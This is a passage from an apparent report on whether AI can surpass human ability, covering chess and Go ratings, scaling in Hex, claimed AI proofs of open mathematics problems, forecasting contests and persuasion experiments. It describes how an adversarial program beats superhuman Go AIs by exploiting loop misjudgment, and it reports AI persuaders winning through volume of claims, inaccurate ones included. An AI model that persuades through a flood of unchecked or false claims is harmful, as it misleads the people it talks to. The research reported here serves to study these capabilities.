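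The challenge does not prove that the children's lives were unpredictable. About 2,100 families is a small sample for learning how 13,000 variables combine, and a pattern too faint to find in it might be obvious among millions of families. Many of the survey answers were missing or inaccurate. The data also stopped six years before the outcomes, and no one could have used them to foresee a factory closure or a new teacher. In a 2024 paper based on interviews with 40 of the families, Ian Lundberg and colleagues described events that happened after the data ended and influences that the survey had not measured.

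The low scores therefore apply only to predictions made from those files, and the challenge cannot show how much richer records would help. A superintelligence limited to the same files would probably have done only a little better than the 160 teams, but one that could choose what to ask the families, and ask again every month, would have had an easier task.

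## How far machines have passed the best humans in games and mathematics

The data from a board game, unlike data about a child's life, include everything that matters. Both players of chess or Go see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play millions of games against itself. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, and one beat a leading Go professional in 2016. Researchers have since asked how far ahead of humans the machines are and how much better than the machines it is possible to play.

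### The chess scale

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, and a player rated *D* points below her opponent can expect an average score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

At a deficit of 700 points, this gives

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{1.75}} = \frac{1}{1+56.2} \approx 1.7\ \text{per cent}$$

If she never wins, she draws about one game in 29. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that a rating is 400 times the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so each 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction.

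| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Early beginner | about 300 |
| Novice | about 800 |
| Expert | 2000 to 2199 |
| Magnus Carlsen, the highest human rating ever | 2882 |
| Perfect play, by older estimates | about 3600 |
| Stockfish 17.1, a free chess program, in May 2026 | 3792 |

The last figure comes from CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that tests chess programs against one another, and the others come from Vinding. He points out that a beginner is more than 2,500 points below Carlsen, while Carlsen is about 700 below the estimate for perfect play. That is roughly the gap between an Expert and Carlsen. Computers also took more than four decades and a millionfold increase in computing power to go from beating novices to beating Garry Kasparov. Vinding infers that the human range is wide and the room above it is small, contrary to Yudkowsky's scale.

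The width of the human range in chess is well established, because long chains of games between people connect beginners to Carlsen. But much of that range comes from training. A beginner who studies for ten years can gain well over 1,000 rating points with the same brain. The range therefore shows how much people can learn about chess, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that human brains are nearly alike.

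### Why the room at the top is hard to measure

The table gives Stockfish a higher rating than perfect play, which is impossible if both ratings are on the same scale. Either the old estimate for perfect play was too low or the scales differ, and probably both are true.

Chess programs get their ratings almost entirely from games against other programs, while people get theirs from games against people. So few rated games are played between the two groups that nobody can say precisely how many points separate the two scales. Even lists made by the same group disagree. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another. Subtracting Carlsen's 2882 from each gives two untrustworthy estimates of how often he could expect a draw, once every 530 games by the first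 list and once every 117 by the second.

When most games are drawn, a large improvement in play near the top produces only a tiny improvement in rating. Most experts believe that chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly. Suppose an engine draws nine games out of ten against a perfect player and loses the tenth. It scores 45 per cent, which puts it only 35 rating points below the perfect player. Halving its losses would gain it just 17 points. Without draws, the gap could be enormous, and if one side lost every game, the rating formula would give no finite gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that performance in games whose best strategy is unknown may be unbounded, depending on the game and on whether draws are possible.

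Perfect play may not earn the highest rating. A player who never makes a losing mistake, but chooses arbitrarily among moves that keep the draw, might let a careful grandmaster draw often. An engine that sets difficult problems for its opponent could score better against people while playing slightly worse chess.

Handicaps give a more direct comparison. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's best players, played four games against the engine Komodo with a different head start in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. He drew three and lost one. Engines have become considerably stronger since then. They already beat people almost every time, so Vinding is right that their results against people can't improve much, but this is little evidence of how much better the game could be understood.

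### Go before and after 2016

In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game begins, and players often express a difference in strength as the size of this handicap. Before 2016, professionals sometimes guessed how many stones they would need against a perfect player, and three was a common guess. Computers seemed far from even the human level. In 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, expected to beat DeepMind's program AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1.

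A stronger version of AlphaGo then beat dozens of leading professionals online without a loss. Ke Jie, the top-ranked player at the time, wrote that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave him a two-stone handicap and still won. The best professionals now seem to need two or three stones against the strongest programs. This is surprisingly close to the old guesses about perfect play, but the comparison is valid only if today's programs are nearly perfect, and nobody knows whether they are.

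Professionals had misjudged particular moves more badly than they had misjudged the overall gap in strength. For example, they had taught students for generations that invading a corner very early in the game was a mistake. AlphaGo often did so and won, and professionals soon copied it.

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study that used a strong Go program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed little for more than six decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to try previously unplayed moves more often, and these were better than earlier novelties.

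A long plateau in human performance is poor evidence of a biological ceiling. Before AlphaGo, Go professionals had stopped improving, even though they played full-time and had been selected from millions of amateurs. They improved again once they had stronger programs to learn from, although they are still two or three stones behind the machines. Chess grandmasters have likewise learned new ideas from AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned entirely by playing against itself.

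### How much strength computing power buys

To measure how play improves with computing power until it is perfect, researchers need a perfect player for comparison. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The program MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

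Once a network had enough computing power to play better than randomly, each tenfold increase added about 500 Elo points until it played perfectly. A network with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9×9 board, a single graphics card reached perfect play in under three hours.

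Jones compares this with a lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many numbers as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. One with ten times as many has odds of ten to one, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same 400 points per tenfold increase as a reference for AI agents, because a system gains that much by making independent attempts and keeping the best. The Hex networks gained somewhat more, at 500 points. Jones suggests that playing Hex may amount to choosing from a pool of strategies that grows with computing power, but he admits that the resemblance could be a coincidence.

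*Two AI Metrics Diverged* also lists Connect Four, the board game Pentago, and the historical records of chess and Go programs as cases where Elo rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. Vinding's history of chess gives a lower rate than Hex. Programs gained about 2,000 points, from a novice's 800 to Kasparov's 2,800 or so, over a millionfold increase in hardware, which is about 330 points per tenfold increase. Better software accounts for part of that gain, so the hardware alone contributed less.

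Whether these returns count as diminishing depends on the scale. In Hex, each extra 500 Elo points takes ten times as much computation as the last. But 500 points also multiply a player's odds of winning by about 18, so the odds grow faster than the computation. Kurzweil's remark that each level of ability takes an exponential increase in computation is true of Elo points because the Elo scale is logarithmic.

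In Hex, each tenfold increase brought about the same gain far below perfect play as it did closer to it. Steady gains in chess, Go or anything else therefore don't show how much room for improvement remains.

### Superhuman programs that lose to a trick

A rating summarises results against ordinary opponents and can hide a serious weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which plays far better than any human. By playing many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, the attacker learned to exploit the way KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a closed loop. The attacker lets KataGo build such a loop and surrounds it. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to save it.

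The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned to use it without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs, winning 14 of 15 games against one of them.

The attacking program otherwise plays Go badly. Human amateurs easily beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because, as Jones notes, they rest on the assumption that a player who beats the winner of a match would also beat the loser.

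Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing the weakness:

- **Practice on the trick.** KataGo's developer added looped positions to its training games. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. When the researchers trained that attacker further, using 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence had taken, it won 92 per cent of games.
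- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defender almost always beat the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games against it.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers built a professional-level program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's. It lost to the same type of attack.

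More search helped KataGo somewhat but did not stop the attacks. One attacker won 56 per cent of games against a KataGo network from May 2024, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

Novices can learn to defend against the loop in minutes, but the programs did not learn a general defense even after training on thousands of examples. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because when a program only plays opponents with the same strengths and habits, its games don't reveal the errors that both sides share.

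However, people learned the trick from a machine, which found it by playing an enormous number of games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses. A human master who lost that way would work out what had happened and be ready for it the next day. The attacks show that a machine can be much better than people on average and still be worse in some positions. They are weaker evidence that people could find such a weakness in an opponent that learns as it plays, or in one they couldn't practise against.

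### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has no perfect player to compare anyone with, and nobody knows how far a mind could surpass the best living mathematicians. Tests show only how quickly machines have reached the top scores. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of problems that Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 of the original 50 problems. But people wrote those problems and knew the answers, so even a perfect score could not show how far a machine had surpassed them.

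Unsolved problems can show that. Epoch AI also has a set of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of them. In the official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two, which would be a good result for any mathematician, but failed on the other 66.

AI companies have reported much larger successes with unreleased models and far more computing power. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In October it published 722 manuscripts from the same model, warning that those without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. In late November, the largest claims stood as follows:

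| Claim | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth fluid motion can break down when an outside force acts (Navier–Stokes) | 8 September, OpenAI | Computer-checked. Clay says the problem has "apparently been settled" and is reviewing it |
| Proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October, OpenAI | Released for specialists to study |
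| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | 26 October, OpenAI | Five outside physicists accept it. The written proof is still secret |
| The Riemann hypothesis | 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude | Computer-checked and certified by outside experts |
| Smooth fluid motion can break down without any outside force | 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | Nobody outside the team can fully check it until they release a data file |

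OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that a fluid acted on by an outside force can develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules allow the outside force, but the institute considers a solution only two years after its publication. OpenAI says it will not claim the prize.

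Most of the confidence in these results comes from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Lean check establishes only the theorem as stated in the code, and it doesn't verify an accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a mismatch between OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes and its written proof. Hansen thinks the code does prove the result, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

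Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had the most thorough public check. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, says in effect that prime numbers stray as little as possible from the formula that predicts how many there are. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several separate checkers, in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

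If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, a belief about the limits of any possible mind is mistaken. The time needed for some searches, which seemed to double with each additional item, would grow more slowly than that, though the searches might still be hard.

### How far ahead the mathematical results put machines

The Navier–Stokes result is a great achievement, but people were not far from it themselves. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer said everyone expected the problem to be the next Millennium problem solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge published AI-assisted results on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

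The model's Yang–Mills proof built on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On his account, the problem needed more work of a kind people could already do, so the proof is better evidence of collective or speed superintelligence than of quality superintelligence. The harder half of the problem, which concerns the masses of particles, is still open, and Witten guesses a solution is "pretty far off".

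The Riemann hypothesis is the strongest case for a lead in quality, since mathematicians had tried to prove it for 167 years and few thought they were close. But Claude had human help. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me". Volume also played a part, since Alpöge says the work ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a person writing ten pages every working day a century. A much shorter proof may exist, and until mathematicians have studied this one, nobody can say whether its central ideas were out of human reach or just required more work than people could do.

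The famous successes also don't show how often the models succeed, because companies rarely announce the problems their models fail to solve. Epoch AI's list of Erdős problems gives a success rate, but for a weaker system. By late 2026, people working with AI could prove things that the best mathematicians had failed to prove without it, but the same technology still failed on many open problems.

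### Rules that stay fixed and answers that can be checked

Mukunda argues that such successes come from fields with plenty of data, fast feedback, and clear right and wrong answers. Go and mathematics fit this description almost perfectly. A Go program learns within minutes whether it won. A system that writes Lean proofs can fail ten thousand times and waste only computing power, because the checker rejects every failure and one success is enough. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that the checker follows fixed logical rules and works nothing like a language model, so it is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

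A company choosing a chief executive has no such checker and, like a parole officer, never learns how the people it turned down would have done. A machine could still choose better than any board of directors, but it would have to learn to do so without the practice that made AlphaZero strong.

Mukunda goes further and expects the power of intelligence to stop growing, because progress comes first in the fields with the best feedback and what remains is harder. He cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But chip density still kept doubling, because the industry kept hiring. If copies of a machine can serve as the extra researchers, rising difficulty need not stop progress, at least where the work doesn't have to wait for experiments.

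Skill at checkable problems may also carry over to other problems. A model that has learned to find gaps in a proof might also find them in a legal argument. How much skill transfers is unknown, and the Go programs are a reason for caution. KataGo learned from millions of games with fixed rules and instant feedback, yet it still had a weakness that its developer did not know about. A machine that advises on diplomacy or medicine would get far less feedback, and nobody could test it a million times to find its mistakes.

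## Testing a predicted human ceiling in forecasting and persuasion

People who predict elections or try to change a voter's mind get far less feedback than a Go program does. In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted that machines would not get far ahead of people in forecasting or persuasion. Few claims about a human ceiling are specific enough to test, but this one is, and researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence on it.

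### Why people might already be near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor make their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They first argue that biology does not constrain human ability, since people became powerful through better knowledge and tools, not better brains. They consider AI another such tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI is the more intelligent of the two.

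They grant that people are slow, and that a chess player working with a program can therefore hardly do better than copy its moves. But they think most work doesn't require fast reactions or long, fast calculations. Where speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

In the last step of their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor think that many tasks have a lot of irreducible error and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, least of all teams equipped with simple software, at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admit that neither prediction is fully precise, since it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such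 as limited patience.

Their chess example shows a problem with the argument from tools. A grandmaster who copies a program's moves plays as well as the program, but her own ability contributes nothing. If AI became that good at most work, still no AI could beat a person with an AI, but we would learn nothing about human thinking from that.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, makes a similar point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by citing a 2017 parody. In it, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues use the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One might claim, for example, that a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train.

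The AI Futures Project accepts that irreducible error limits forecasting but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". Its writers point out that the best known forecasting method has kept changing. In 1980 it would have been professional pundits, in 2010 individual superforecasters (people selected for an exceptional record in predicting world events), and in 2020 teams of superforecasters. Anyone who had declared a ceiling at one of those dates would have been wrong. The writers also argue that there was no evolutionary pressure to perfect the skill, because early humans did not compete in forecasting contests. But they concede that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that forecasting may have little room left for improvement.

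The history shows that earlier ceilings were false, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement remains, because records can keep improving by smaller and smaller amounts as they approach a limit. To find out how much room remains, we need to measure how good forecasts are.

### How to score a forecast

The simplest common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. A forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, and the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is (*p* − *o*)², so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent probability scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

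Suppose that, given all the available information, the event has a chance *q* of happening. The forecaster's average score is then

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the forecaster's own error, and *q*(1 − *q*) is the irreducible error. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and still scores 0.21 on average. A forecaster who says 80 per cent scores 0.22. Her mistake of ten percentage points adds less than 5 per cent to her average score, and luck easily hides a difference that small. Telling the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence would take more than 300 questions like this one.

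Nobody can observe *q* for an election, which happens only once, so the score alone doesn't reveal how much of the error is irreducible.

Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs several of the contests between people and machines, uses logarithms instead. When it compares a team of AI systems ("bots") with a team of people on a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{people}}}$$

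where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Zero means that the teams did equally well. If the people gave the actual outcome 70 per cent, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 57 per cent.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs an ongoing test called ForecastBench, announced that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The test has dataset questions, about how a published series of figures, such as a share price, will change. It also has market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events.

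According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several language models. The institute tested the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, which means that if they were, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

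On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. On dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in early results. Dataset questions suit machines because answering them mostly means looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar changes have happened.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, and it estimates statistically how well they would have done on later questions. It warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the estimate with a direct comparison.

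Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected strongly. Its *Not So Fast* says that the 2024 figures come from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and in randomised trials teams consistently did better than individuals. Good Judgment also criticises the questions. One of the market questions was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is very different from the problems that governments and companies bring to forecasters.

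A further objection is that the systems may be copying the market prices they are shown. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Copying is a good strategy on this test. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark, finds that 442 of its 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. A market price combines the judgement of many people, so a system that reproduces it can do as well as the crowd without forecasting anything itself.

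Good Judgment's own evidence for a human lead is weaker. The company cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI relied heavily on the market and only equalled it. The superforecasters did better, for example by giving a cut in September 2025 a probability of 100 per cent while the market was in the low 90s. But the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year. A forecaster who says 100 per cent instead of 92 improves her Brier score by 0.006 when she is right, and a single miss outweighs the gains from twenty such successes. The superforecasters' confidence may have been justified, but there have been too few decisions to show that it was.

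### Contests against live forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems came first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, and humans came third and fourth. The questions included the price of oil and whether European countries would restrict data centres. One Texan, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning system, and he says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

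Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the top two places in the previous Cup and an AI took third. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. The human entrants also may not be the best forecasters in the world. The scoring rewards forecasters for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which helps a program that can check the news all day on every question.

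FutureEval, another Metaculus contest, is a better test of the prediction. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. Each team's answer to a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities. The table gives the bots' score, where a negative number means the professionals did better. The figures come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, except for the last interval, which is calculated from the p-value.

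| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

In the summer contest, which Wilson reported on 1 December 2026, the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question. That is about the gap there would be if they gave the actual outcome a probability of 70 per cent and the bots gave it 69.8. The p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. Either team could have been several points better.

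The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, evidently because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the bots closed most of the gap. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

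### Why a draw does not reveal a ceiling

As machines get better at forecasting, they should catch up with people and then stop improving if people are at the limit of what anyone can foresee, or overtake them if people are well below it. We can't tell which is true from equal scores alone.

The forecasts contain more information than the scores. Two forecasters who were both at the limit and had the same information would give every event the same probability, but the teams in FutureEval gave different ones. In the spring contest, which Metaculus describes in detail, the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The confidence interval implies that the head-to-head score typically varied by about 18 points from question to question, which is roughly the difference in score when one team gives the actual outcome a probability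 of 60 per cent and the other gives it 72.

Such disagreement leaves room for improvement. If the teams give probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the Brier score of their average is

$$\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}-o\right)^2 = \frac{(p_1-o)^2+(p_2-o)^2}{2} - \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4}$$

When two teams have the same overall score but give different probabilities, the average of their forecasts beats both, so neither team forecasts as well as their combined information allows. But with forecasts of 60 and 72 per cent, the gain is only 0.0036, or less than 2 per cent of either team's error on such a question. This calculation shows that there is some room for improvement and that a simple average would capture little of it, but it can't show how much a far better forecaster would gain.

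Differences among people suggest that greater skill can still improve forecasts a good deal. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Nobody has found a natural limit just above the skill of the best forecasters.

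The bots also have faults that their makers can probably correct. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company called Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the bots cannot read some web pages that people can, and are sometimes too confident. He takes this as a sign that they are not close to their ceiling. He used to think judgement would keep people ahead, but now thinks forecasters often use it as a substitute for analysis that would take too long, and that an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville has a commercial interest in the technology, but his explanation fits the Cup's results and contradicts the assumption that speed rarely matters.

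Reading more sources can also lower the irreducible error, as better instruments do. A machine could therefore outperform the best people without being better at judging the same evidence. Other limits, such as chaos and unrecorded information, would still apply to both.

The prediction about geopolitical forecasting has held so far. The professionals in FutureEval are trained humans, and in a sense a team, since their forecasts are combined into a median. No bot team has beaten them. An AI did win the Metaculus Cup, but against an open field and in a contest too short to establish a meaningful lead. Both contests also mix geopolitics with business, science and sport, so neither measures exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor described. Their explanation is less well supported than their prediction, because bots went from far behind the professionals to a draw with them in about a year and show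 no sign yet of levelling off at or below the professionals' level.

People may keep a lead over AI systems on harder kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts of how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters, but better measurements were months away. The usual tournaments cover only a few months, so they reveal little about forecasts years ahead.

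### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Persuasion has no official ranking, so researchers had to find strong human competitors and pay them to try hard. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They published their plans in advance, which stops researchers from picking a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

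In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages about it with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so that the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

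The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited 87 people who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

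| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, changed opinions by about 13 points. They converted 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed a proposal, while the human groups converted between 24 and 34 per cent.

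For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts. On a like-for-like measure, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. Only about one point of that drop came from the debaters' improvement, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and the rest came from the AI doing slightly worse than in the first experiment.

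No individual persuader appeared to match the AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each person in the first two experiments, and the best, a coached debater, scored 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. These estimates are adjusted towards each group's average because each person had few conversations, so they may understate the best persuaders. Even without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, while about 16 would be expected by chance.

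The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After talking with an AI or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

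Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

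### An advantage in words per minute

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds each. The AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers had a version of the AI write messages about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

The AI's advantage disappeared. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the slowed version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two. Both had conversations of several exchanges. The slowed AI's conversations lasted about as many turns as the fast AI's, so the fast AI's advantage did not come just from talking for longer.

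With more words, the fast version of the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. After Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders did not differ significantly. Participants also rated the slowed AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, but its ratings for making them feel understood fell only about half as much.

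This is strong evidence that throughput produced the advantage, but exactly how it did so is unclear. The researchers changed message length and delay together, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. More claims might persuade because each adds a little, because one of them is more likely to matter to a particular person, or because a long list looks like a strong case. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

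In Bostrom's terms, the AI's advantage was speed. At human pace, it argued about as well as some of the best debaters in the world after weeks of preparation, which is impressive but not superhuman. The fast version shows that human-level arguments can produce superhuman results when there are enough of them. Narayanan and Kapoor had set speed aside as irrelevant to most work, but it accounted for the AI's advantage in persuasion, one of the two areas they chose.

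An advantage of this kind has a limit, because the other person has to read the messages and may stop if they are too long. Six messages of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, which take a typical adult about seven minutes to read, or half the length of the usual conversation. If throughput is the cause, the AI's lead should be smaller in speech, because people can't follow a voice five times as fast as a human one. The experiments used only text, so they did not test this.

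The rules of the experiment also limited the human persuaders. To keep AI-generated text out of the conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and people could not type while they waited for a reply. A team of debaters with a file of prepared answers, the kind of team with simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, could have sent far more facts and might have closed much of the gap. The persuaders and their audience were also strangers, and people may respond differently to a friend or their own doctor.

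### Persuading people to act against their own interest

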